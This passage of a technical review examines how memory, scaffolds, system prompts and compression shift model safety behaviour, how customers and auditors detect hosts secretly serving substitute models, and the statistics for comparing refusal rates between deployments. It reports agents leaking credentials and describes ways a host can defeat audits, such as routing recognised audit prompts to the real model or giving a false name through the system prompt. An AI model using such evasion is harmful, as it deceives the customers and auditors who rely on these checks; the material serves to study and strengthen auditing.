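The group also tested developer assistants that can read passwords and other credentials. Longer memory led to more leaks in all seven combinations of model and software. GPT-5.4 leaked credentials in 10% of tests on the OpenClaw platform and 30% on the SecLaw platform. There were only 20 test tasks, so the gap is about four tasks.

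The office rates overstate the everyday risk because the stress test used requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. A random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also cautions that research on memory risks does not show how common they are in deployed systems.

Memories unrelated to the task can also change how an agent uses its tools. Dabas and colleagues gave eight models personal memories that reflected a trait such as impatience, for example a habit of skimming novels. They then gave the models professional tasks, such as merging a large product catalogue. The memories changed 38–83% of the critical tool settings to a worse value, such as "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive", compared with 5–12% for neutral memories.

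These are worst cases because the group refined its 105 scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. When it used memories written for a different scenario, the extra drift compared with neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. Much of GPT-5.4's drift therefore came from wording that happened to match the tool's settings.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the stored memories pushed activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to favour speed or low cost. Stored memories can thus work like an unintended addition to the system prompt.

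Long conversations could have a similar effect because earlier turns are also part of the input. xAI blamed earlier posts in a thread for some of Grok's replies, but none of the studies above measured how refusals change over a long chat.

### Agent scaffolds

A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. It supplies prompts and tools, and may split a task into several calls to the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared six models answering directly and through three scaffolds, using 60,112 scored replies on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals.

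The ReAct scaffold, which alternates reasoning with actions, and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third scaffold, map-reduce, which divides a question among several calls and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

The map-reduce result may reflect a change in question format rather than a drop in the models' safety. The scaffold usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on, so the models were answering open questions. In a separate experiment, switching to open questions, and to the scoring method they require, moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests.

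The average also hides opposite effects. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Testing one of these models with map-reduce would therefore not have reliably predicted the effect on the other.

Scaffolds affect ability too. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different scaffolds rank the same models in the same order. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark but 0.15 on another, so which model looked best there could depend largely on the scaffold.

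Gringras did not test whether scaffolds affect scheming or other deliberate deception, and Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test agents. So their results are weak evidence about how a new prompt or scaffold would change an agent's most harmful actions.

### Training behaviour to hold under any prompt

If developers could train a model to behave safely under any system prompt, these differences between deployments would matter much less. Training has a strong influence. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, the choice of model explained far more of the variation in refusals than the choice of prompt. Grok's answers on social questions also changed little when xAI edited its system prompt.

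The threshold for refusing changed in all 13 models, under prompts that weren't designed to jailbreak them. Claude's refusals were the most stable, but they came mainly from a filter outside the model.

A model whose behaviour never changed would also be less useful, because businesses rely on system prompts to adapt it. A homework helper for children should refuse more requests than a tool for security researchers. Developers train models to give system instructions priority over a user's. This helps a business enforce its rules but gives more power to whoever writes the system prompt.

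A more modest aim is to make a few refusals, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, hold under every system prompt. The experiments above cannot show whether training achieves this. None of their prompts told a model to abandon its safety rules, and these refusals would also have to withstand prompts that an attacker has refined over thousands of attempts. A filter can enforce a fixed limit without relying on the model's training, but it protects only the deployments that include it.

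## Can a customer or auditor tell which version is being served?

A customer can often detect that a host has swapped in a different model, using a few hundred ordinary requests that cost less than a dollar. Compressed copies are harder to spot, especially 8-bit ones, and a host that recognizes an auditor's requests can send them to the real model. Stronger proof usually requires the host's cooperation.

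An auditor normally sees only the text of the replies, though some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

### False alarms and power

An auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the endpoint serves the claimed model, and flags the endpoint if its replies would be too unlikely under that hypothesis. The audit's *false-alarm rate* is how often it flags an endpoint that serves the claimed model, and its *power* is how often it flags one that doesn't.

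Suppose the real model answers a certain kind of question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A cheaper substitute gives A 40%, B 30% and C 30%. The auditor asks 100 such questions and flags the endpoint if at least 16 answers are C.

- The real model gives about ten Cs and reaches 16 only 4% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 4%.
- The substitute gives about 30 Cs, so the power is over 99%.
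- If the host uses the substitute for only a tenth of the requests, C makes up 12% of the answers and the power falls to 14%.

The cut-off of 16 assumes that every honest host uses the same settings. If an honest host runs the real model at a temperature of 1.5 instead of 1, the share of Cs rises to about 16%, and the test flags this host half the time. Honest hosts also differ in their penalties, default system prompts, engines and number formats. The null hypothesis therefore has to be *composite*, meaning that it covers many legitimate configurations. Adding configurations to it reduces false alarms but makes real substitutions harder to detect.

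The auditor has to decide which versions count as legitimate. A 4-bit copy may be acceptable to a customer who wants cheap summaries but not to one who relies on the original model's refusals.

### Tests that need only text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the audit as a comparison of two samples, one from the endpoint and one from a trusted copy of the model. They measured the distance between the samples with the maximum mean discrepancy:

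MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the trusted copy, z and z′ are two from the endpoint, E is an average over such pairs, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. In the example above, k can be 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the real model match 46% of the time, two from the substitute 34%, and one from each 36%, so the MMD is 0.46 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.08. The MMD is zero when the two distributions are identical. The auditor can test whether chance could produce a value this large by shuffling all the replies into two random groups many times and recomputing the MMD each time.

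With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11, including all of Perplexity's. Together AI, which co-author Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers say they did not share the results with any host before publication.

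The null hypothesis covered only 32-bit and 16-bit weights at matching settings, so some of the 11 may have been honest hosts with unusual configurations. A later experiment in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is a serious problem. The two-sample test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials that used the correct model but varied the system prompt, temperature and added documents.

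Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduced the number of requests to one per prompt. The auditor draws 100 replies to the same prompt from a local copy and scores every reply by how far down the model's list of likely tokens its words tend to be. The endpoint's reply then gets a position between 0 and 1:

r = (replies with a lower score + U × replies with the same score) / 100

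The counts are of the 100 local replies, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint serves the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. In the example, A would occupy the bottom 60% of the range, B the next 30% and C the top 10%. The substitute would put 30% of its answers in that top 10%. A standard test then checks whether the values of r from 100 prompts are spread evenly.

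Zhu and colleagues used real user prompts, which a host would find hard to distinguish from normal traffic. They varied the share of replies from a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit copies of three small models but only 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit copies. The test allows 5% false alarms, so a power of 0.05 means it did not detect the substitution. Hidden jailbreak prompts were much easier to detect, at 0.86–0.90.

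### Partial substitution and honest variation

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for hosts that replace only some of the replies. They reasoned that an unusual temperature or penalty makes all of a host's replies somewhat more or less surprising to the claimed model, while a substitute produces individual replies that stand out. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights and follows three steps:

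1. Run the claimed model over each returned reply and calculate how surprising the reply is. The surprisal of a token, s, is −log of its probability. H is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that position, and σ² is its variance. The reply's score is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ², with both sums running over its tokens.
2. Recalculate the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, and keep the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's own settings.
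3. Count the replies that still score above 3, and flag the endpoint if there are too many.

To set the limit, Mei and colleagues generated replies from the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They found the 95th percentile of the count in simulated audits for each configuration and used the highest of these values. With 200 requests, the limit was five to eight replies, depending on the model and the type of request.

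The test's highest false alarm rate was 6.9% across 26 real endpoints that appeared to be honest. The table shows how often the test flagged a mix of 200 replies in which 10% came from an actual substitute model and the rest from the claimed model. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and used default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
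|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

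The test detected the substitute model at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings. In the three settings where it failed, the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model. With long replies, the test detected this older model 69% of the time when one host served it and never when the developer's platform did, so the result also depends on where the substitute is hosted.

The results depend heavily on the range of configurations treated as honest. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and presence penalties out of that range, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short replies. They also calibrated versions of the two earlier tests on the full range, and neither had any power to detect 10% substitution. They had adapted both tests, for example by using two replies per prompt in the two-sample test, but a separate check with ten replies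 per prompt, closer to the original design, also detected nothing.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a model is uncompressed, because the test counts 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations. Endpoints that serve 4-bit copies passed about 99% or more of the audits with short replies. A host that adds its own system prompt, however, failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with long ones.

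### Probabilities from a trusted reference

An auditor who cannot run a large open-weight model may be able to use the developer's own endpoint as a reference. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, need token probabilities from this reference but only text from the endpoint under test. They send each of 12 fixed prompts 50 times, sort the one-token answers into categories, and compare the frequencies with the reference's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

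D = Σ θᵢ log(θᵢ / πᵢ)

θᵢ is the endpoint's share of answers in category i and πᵢ is the reference's probability. For the substitute in the example above, D is 0.17. Wu and colleagues subtract the amount that chance alone would produce, so an identical endpoint should score about zero.

DeepSeek's official endpoint scored −0.0007 when compared with itself. Six third-party endpoints scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test rejected all six. The null hypothesis was that an endpoint matches one reference deployment, so a rejection could mean a different model or the same model run with a different engine or number format. DeepInfra's endpoint, which was labelled as 8-bit, had the lowest of the six scores.

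A second part of the test is meant to detect occasional faults. Each endpoint generates 20 replies of 500 tokens, and the auditor measures how far the average surprisal of each reply is from its expected value. StreamLake had the smallest median deviation of the seven endpoints but the second-largest maximum. A host with a few badly configured servers could produce this pattern. The results of both parts of the test had little detectable association with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, so a rejected endpoint does not necessarily give worse answers.

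### Obscure facts as a fingerprint

Outsiders can't run closed models such as Claude themselves because they don't have the weights. Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, compares a reseller's answers with those of the official service on questions about facts at the edge of the model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. A model often gives the same answer each time it is asked such a question, even when the answer is wrong, while other models answer differently.

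The auditor asks the official model to suggest questions about obscure numerical facts and keeps those it answers consistently. The auditor can drop any question that a cheap comparison model answers the same way. The auditor then asks the official model the remaining questions again to see how often it contradicts itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 1.3% of 224 questions. To allow for chance, KBF uses the upper 99% confidence limit of this rate, here about 4.4%. It flags a reseller if a binomial test shows that the reseller's answers differ from the official model's significantly more often than that.

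In controlled tests, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a cheaper model or one in the same price class, with no false alarms in 16 trials. Fang and colleagues then audited 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms and flagged 12. Ten of these claimed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit. On one platform, 47.9% of the supposed Opus answers differed from the official ones, compared with a self-disagreement rate of 4.3%. A cheaper substitute is a likely explanation for a gap that large, though the test cannot identify the cause.

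KBF tolerates compression even more than API-TAIL does, and it flagged none of nine endpoints serving quantized copies. KBF's questions also go out of date. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 official endpoints after six months, GLM-5's disagreement with its earlier answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, so an auditor using the old questions could have wrongly accused an honest reseller.

### Ways to pass an audit

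Cai and colleagues compared the methods available in early 2025, mainly on how well they detect hosts that secretly serve 8-bit copies. The last column gives a way a dishonest host could defeat each method.

| Method | Result | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text | 49–52% correct, where guessing gives 50% | None needed |
| Ask the model what it is | Often names the family, but not the size or precision | A system prompt with a false name |
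| Two-sample test | Less than 20% power for the smaller models | Replace only a fifth of the replies |
| Benchmark scores | Mostly too close to separate | Send known benchmark questions to the real model |
| Compare exact replies at temperature zero | No match in 100 prompts, even with the claimed model | None needed |
| Compare token probabilities | The strongest signal, though engines and chips add noise | Stop returning probabilities |

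Benchmark scores can be too close for a customer or auditor to tell which version is being served. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Checking whether replies exactly match those of a reference copy also fails, because batching and different inference engines change replies even when the weights are the same.

Selective routing is harder to counter than compression. A host can keep a list of public test prompts, answer those with the real model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Wu and colleagues point out that this defeats any audit limited to the listed prompts, and that secret prompts only delay the problem because the host sees them when they arrive. Ordinary-looking prompts, as in the rank-based test and API-TAIL, make auditors harder to recognize, but a host could also treat certain accounts differently. *Real Money, Fake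 Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, therefore warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service. It used the two-sample test and found that one reseller's GPT-5 differed from the official model on mathematics and science questions.

### Recomputing the replies

An auditor who knows the random numbers behind a reply can check each token instead of comparing distributions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) relies on seeded sampling, in which the seed fixes the noise that the engine adds to each logit. A host and an auditor who share a seed should therefore nearly always get the same token.

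Suppose "Sorry" has a logit of 2 and "Sure" has a logit of 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives them noise of 0.3 and 1.7 respectively. The totals are 2.3 and 1.7, so the model should write "Sorry". If the host returned "Sure", its token falls short by 0.6. A rounding error normally causes a mismatch only when the totals are almost tied. The auditor averages these shortfalls over many tokens and flags the host if the average is larger than that of honest deployments. Checking a reply takes less compute than generating it, because the model can read back a finished reply faster than it can write one.

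With a matching seed, over 98% of tokens were identical between honest deployments. Karvonen and colleagues' method separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit KV cache. A host with a compressed model can fool a simpler check based on average token probability by adjusting the temperature, but the researchers found that this did not work against their method.

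The auditor still has to choose how much deviation to tolerate. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, with the same weights and settings, the deviations were about as large as those from compressing the KV cache to 8 bits. A tolerance wide enough to accept Hugging Face's software would therefore also accept the compressed cache, and compressed caches have weakened refusals in some models. Hosts and customers could require an exact match if both used a deterministic engine on identical hardware, but few share the same set-up.

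Anyone can use the method on an open-weight model by sending requests at temperature zero, where the seed does not matter. For a closed model, the auditor would need access to the weights. The method also checks only the replies it is given, so a host that recognizes the auditor's requests can still send them to a faithful deployment. A customer could make this harder by checking a random sample of past replies from ordinary use.

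Karvonen and colleagues also tested a variant in which the host sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations with each reply. This variant detected 4-bit copies from two tokens. But the record shows only that someone ran the right model over the text. A host could generate the reply another way and compute the record afterwards, although this would save it little money.

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need for a tolerance, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days to prove.

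### Attested hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how some chips can report which software they are running. The processor runs the program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. The processor computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the loaded program changes, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer sends a fresh random number for the processor to include in the signed report, so the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one. The customer compares the hash with the expected one.

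With the signed report, the customer has to trust the manufacturer instead of the host, and attackers may still extract secrets through physical access or by observing how the chip behaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the customer also needs a reliable, up-to-date list of expected hashes.

This protection slows the model modestly. When Cai and colleagues used it to serve Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, output fell by 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. Lack of adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon rent out machines with trusted execution but do not offer it for model requests through Vertex AI or Bedrock, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service. *Beyond Training* estimates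 that hosts could comply within two or three years if a regulator required attestation.

An attestation covers only what goes into the hash. If the host hashes the engine and the weights but loads the system prompt later, the customer learns nothing about the prompt, which can change refusal rates by more than 80 percentage points. *AEX* (2026) notes that hardware attestation identifies the code and environment but does not, by default, cover the requests and replies of a language-model service. Covering them would require software that ties each reply to the attested program.

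Even a complete attestation shows only that the expected code and weights are running. A host could prove that it serves a published 4-bit build, but that build might still comply with harmful requests that the original model refuses. Someone has to test the build itself to find out.

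## How should a test separate a real difference from noise?

To compare two deployments, a tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, send both the same prompts, and compare the response labels prompt by prompt. The margin of error should also account for the variation relevant to the conclusion. A precise estimate of one build's refusal rate can still poorly predict the rate for the next build from the same training method.

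### Four sources of variance

Suppose a developer trains B builds with the same data and method but different training seeds, sends each build the same N harmful prompts, and samples k replies to each prompt. The average refusal rate then has a variance of

b²/B + p²/N + m²/(NB) + s²/(NBk)

Each lower-case letter except k is a standard deviation:

- b is how much the builds differ in their overall refusal rates.
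- p is how much the prompts differ in how often the builds refuse them.
- m is the build-by-prompt term. Two builds with the same overall rate may refuse different prompts, and m measures how much they do so.
- s is the variation between replies when one build answers the same prompt repeatedly.

The formula comes from generalizability theory, which test designers use to decide how many questions and human raters an exam needs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the theory to language models, with different wordings of a prompt in place of builds.

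The table shows an example with 400 prompts and 10 replies to each. The standard deviations are hypothetical.

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance with one build | Variance with five builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0.03 | 0.000900 | 0.000180 |
| Prompt | 0.30 | 0.000225 | 0.000225 |
| Build-by-prompt | 0.15 | 0.000056 | 0.000011 |
| Sampling | 0.25 | 0.000016 | 0.000003 |
| Total | | 0.001197 | 0.000419 |
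| Standard error (square root of the total) | | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |

With one build, three quarters of the variance comes from the build term. Collecting more replies per prompt cannot reduce that term, because k appears only in the last term. The standard error would be 3.4 points with unlimited replies to each prompt, and 3.0 with unlimited prompts. Testing five builds with one reply per prompt would reduce the standard error to 2.1 points, using half as many replies in total as the one-build test.

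According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, most of the uncertainty in some model rankings on agent benchmarks came from testing with only two or three scaffolds. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of those rankings by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The formula assumes that every build gets the same prompts. If the set happens to contain unusually blatant requests, all the builds look safer than they are, and adding builds does not correct this. If each build got its own set of prompts, the prompt term would shrink to p²/(NB), and the standard error for five builds would fall to 1.5 points. But the builds would then be harder to compare, because any difference between them could come from the prompts.

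A tester can estimate a term only by varying the factor behind it. One build gives no information about b, so the tester has to take a value from other experiments. Five builds give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. With one reply per prompt, the tester cannot separate m from s. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

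### Random draws and fixed choices

The 4,000 replies from one build in the example have three different standard errors, depending on what the tester wants to claim.

| Claim | What counts as random | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| This build refuses a certain share of requests on these 400 prompts | Replies | 0.4 points |
| This build refuses that share of similar prompts | Replies and prompts | 1.7 points |
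| This training method produces builds that refuse that share of similar prompts | Replies, prompts and builds | 3.5 points |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, examines the difference between the first two claims. It calls a model's performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

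A factor counts as random if the tester wants to generalize to values that were not in the test. Training seed is a random factor because the next training run will use a different seed. Precision is a fixed factor when the test compares a 4-bit and a 16-bit build of one checkpoint, because a customer wants to know how each of those two builds behaves, not how they behave on average.

Suppose a developer trains one build with each of two methods, and the builds' refusal rates on the same 400 prompts differ by 5 points. With the illustrative numbers, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points if the developer only wants to compare these two builds, so they almost certainly differ. If the developer wants to know which method is better, each build counts as a random draw from the builds its method could produce. The standard error is then 4.4 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be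 chance.

By the same reasoning, a test of one compressed copy can show that this 4-bit build refuses less than the 16-bit original, but not that 4-bit compression generally weakens refusals. To support the general claim, a researcher needs to test many checkpoints and treat them as random draws. The host is a fixed effect when the customer chooses it and a random effect when a routing service does.

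*Agent Evaluation Reliability* shows that a benchmark's reliability can depend on what it is used to rank. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 when the researchers ranked combinations of model and scaffold, treating each combination as a fixed product. It was 0.15 to 0.84 when they tried to rank the underlying models regardless of scaffold. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), agreement between repeated runs with one prompt and one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

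### McNemar's test on the prompts that changed

Suppose a company is considering moving a model to a new host. It sends the same 400 harmful prompts to the current host and the new one, collects one reply to each prompt from each host, and labels the replies. It then counts how often each pair of labels occurs.

| | New host refuses | New host complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old host refuses | 312 | 28 |
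| Old host complies | 12 | 48 |

Of 400 prompts, the old host refuses 340 (85%) and the new one refuses 324 (81%). The 360 prompts with matching labels don't help to show which host refuses more, so McNemar's test uses only the 40 whose labels changed. Of these, 28 are refused only by the old host and 12 only by the new one. If the hosts had the same refusal rate, each of the 40 would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur 1.7% of the time. The difference is therefore significant at the usual 5% level.

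The shift is (28 − 12) / 400, or 4 percentage points. Its standard error is

√[(28 + 12)/400 − 0.04²] / √400 = 0.0157

This gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 7.1 points. If the company ignored the pairing and treated the two rates as results from separate sets of prompts, the interval would run from −1.2 to 9.2 points, which includes zero, so the company would miss the difference.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this test to check changes to how they served Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each changed deployment with the original on 25,282 benchmark questions. They labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, but the method works the same way for refusals.

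| Change | Only original correct | Only changed version correct | Labels changed | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| A100 chips instead of H100 | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit (FP8) build | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 | Below 0.000001 |

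The p-value is the chance of a loss at least this large if the change did no harm. The 8-bit build and the 8-bit cache changed almost the same number of labels, but only the cache lowered accuracy. The first row shows how much a deployment differs from itself, which makes it a useful check for any test. The 8-bit copies in Kaya's compression experiment served a similar purpose.

Kübler and colleagues tested only for losses. A safety tester will usually want a two-sided test, as in the example of the two hosts, because refusing too much is also a problem. Testing many deployments requires a stricter threshold. At the 5% level, 20 deployments identical to the reference would produce one false alarm on average.

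To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose labels are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times and removed the questions that it always or never answered correctly. This nearly halved one benchmark and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 questions whose labels changed with 4-bit weights. The shortcut is riskier for refusals, because the prompts a model always refuses may include the most dangerous ones. A tester who drops those prompts would miss a faulty deployment that had begun to answer them.

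### Repeated replies and related prompts

McNemar's test needs one label per prompt. If each deployment replies to each prompt several times, the tester can calculate each deployment's refusal rate on each prompt and subtract one rate from the other. The average of these differences is the shift in refusal rate, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

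Repeating replies helps more when comparing two fixed builds on the same prompts than when measuring a single rate, because prompt difficulty largely cancels out and sampling noise makes up more of the remaining error. With the illustrative numbers, increasing from one reply per prompt to ten reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.1 to 1.2 points. More than ten would gain almost nothing, because the build-by-prompt term alone contributes 1.1 points.

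*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern in real benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the results or averaging repeated answers alone reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

Lowering the temperature also removes sampling noise, but it changes the model's behaviour too. For that reason, Miller (2024) advises against it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature.

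All these calculations assume independent prompts. Jailbreak tests often reuse a few attack templates, so one template that works on a deployment can change dozens of labels at once. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. A test with 1,000 prompts built from ten templates may contain much less evidence about new templates than its size suggests.

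### Equivalence tests

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose the company had sent just 50 prompts to each host, and four changed from refusal to compliance while one changed the other way. The p-value would be 0.38, so the difference would not be significant. But the 95% interval for the drop in refusals would run from about −3 to 15 percentage points, so the company could not rule out a serious problem.

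*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends an equivalence test for claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a loss or a gain larger than the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

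In the test with 400 prompts, the 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 6.6 points, so the company could not claim that the hosts are equivalent within 5 points. It could claim equivalence within 7 points, but few companies would accept a loss that large.

Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes many prompts. If two deployments have the same refusal rate but 10% of labels differ between them, a test needs about 2,100 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 percentage points. With 400 prompts, the margin would have to be about 4.6 points for the same chance.

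In the study of agent scaffolds, Gringras set an equivalence margin of 2 points, the smallest difference that might plausibly affect a deployment decision. The 0.8-point drop with the ReAct scaffold was statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. Only four of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks passed the equivalence test. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the 90% interval for ReAct's effect ran from −0.72 to +0.31 points, which is within the margin, while the multi-agent scaffold lowered the score by 7.55 points.

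The same margin allows a larger relative increase in harmful answers when the refusal rate is higher, as Gringras also points out. If a model's refusal rate falls from 80% to 78%, the model gives 10% more harmful answers. If the rate falls from 99% to 97%, it gives three times as many. For a model that almost always refuses, a tester should choose a smaller margin or set a limit on the ratio.

The tester also has to choose the margin before seeing the results. If the tester picks the smallest margin that the data satisfy, the test will always succeed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins calculated afterwards "exclusion bounds". These bounds show which effects the data rule out, but not that the remaining effects are too small to matter.

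### Current guidance

Miller's 2024 paper, written at Anthropic, applied standard statistical methods from other sciences to language-model testing. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and calculating beforehand how many questions a test needs. In the paper's example, a test needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time. The formulas account for variation between questions and between answers, but not between builds.

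NIST's 2026 statistical report, which analyses 22 models on three benchmarks, recommends that evaluators state their assumptions and separate the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. Both kinds of variation can differ between tasks even when average scores match. The models averaged about 83% on both a logic task and a task about tables, but their answers to the same question varied more on the logic task, while their scores varied more between questions on the table task. More repeats of each question would therefore help most on the logic task, and more questions would help most on the table task.

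NIST also published a draft guide on running automated benchmarks and reporting the results, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. Princeton University researchers responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which pointed NIST to their work on the reliability of agents.

The most detailed advice on serving comes from NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to run several trials per question, report uncertainty, and remember that replies can vary even at temperature zero. It also warns that hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and asks evaluators to record the provider and any known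 serving details.

The guide mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes refusal tests and tests of how a model tends to behave, although most of its advice applies to them too. To detect faulty deployments, it has evaluators compare results on an exploratory set with the developer's published scores. This check is weak because the guide suggests as few as two to five questions for the set. A deployment whose accuracy had fallen from 90% to 80% would still get at least four out of five questions right 74% of the time.

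Research papers have similar reporting rules. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces an author checklist with questions about which sources of variation the error bars cover and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether an error bar of 2 points covers only repeated replies or also new prompts and new training runs.

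The date of a test also matters, because Epoch AI found that hosts served new models noticeably worse than established ones. In its comparison of hosts, Epoch AI also counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after several attempts, which substantially lowered some hosts' scores. A team with a different rule for errors would have measured different scores on the same endpoints.

For another team to repeat a safety test, the report should record:

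- the exact model identifier or file revision, the number format and compression method, and the training seeds if there are several builds
- the host, the dates of the test, and whether a routing service could change the host
- the engine and its version, the type and number of chips, the precision of the KV cache, and any deterministic mode, as far as the tester knows them
- the full system prompt, chat template, tools and stored memory, and whether safety filters were on
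- the temperature, other sampling settings, seeds, reasoning effort and length limits
- every prompt, how the tester chose it, which prompts share a template or source, and the number of replies to each
- the judge's exact version, instructions and temperature, and how well its labels matched human ones
- the number of errors and empty replies, the rule for retries, and how the tester scored failures
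- the sources of variation in the error bars, and any margin or main comparison fixed before the test
- the version of the test code, and every reply with its label and prompt number, so that others can make paired comparisons

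## What does approval of a model cover when deployments differ?

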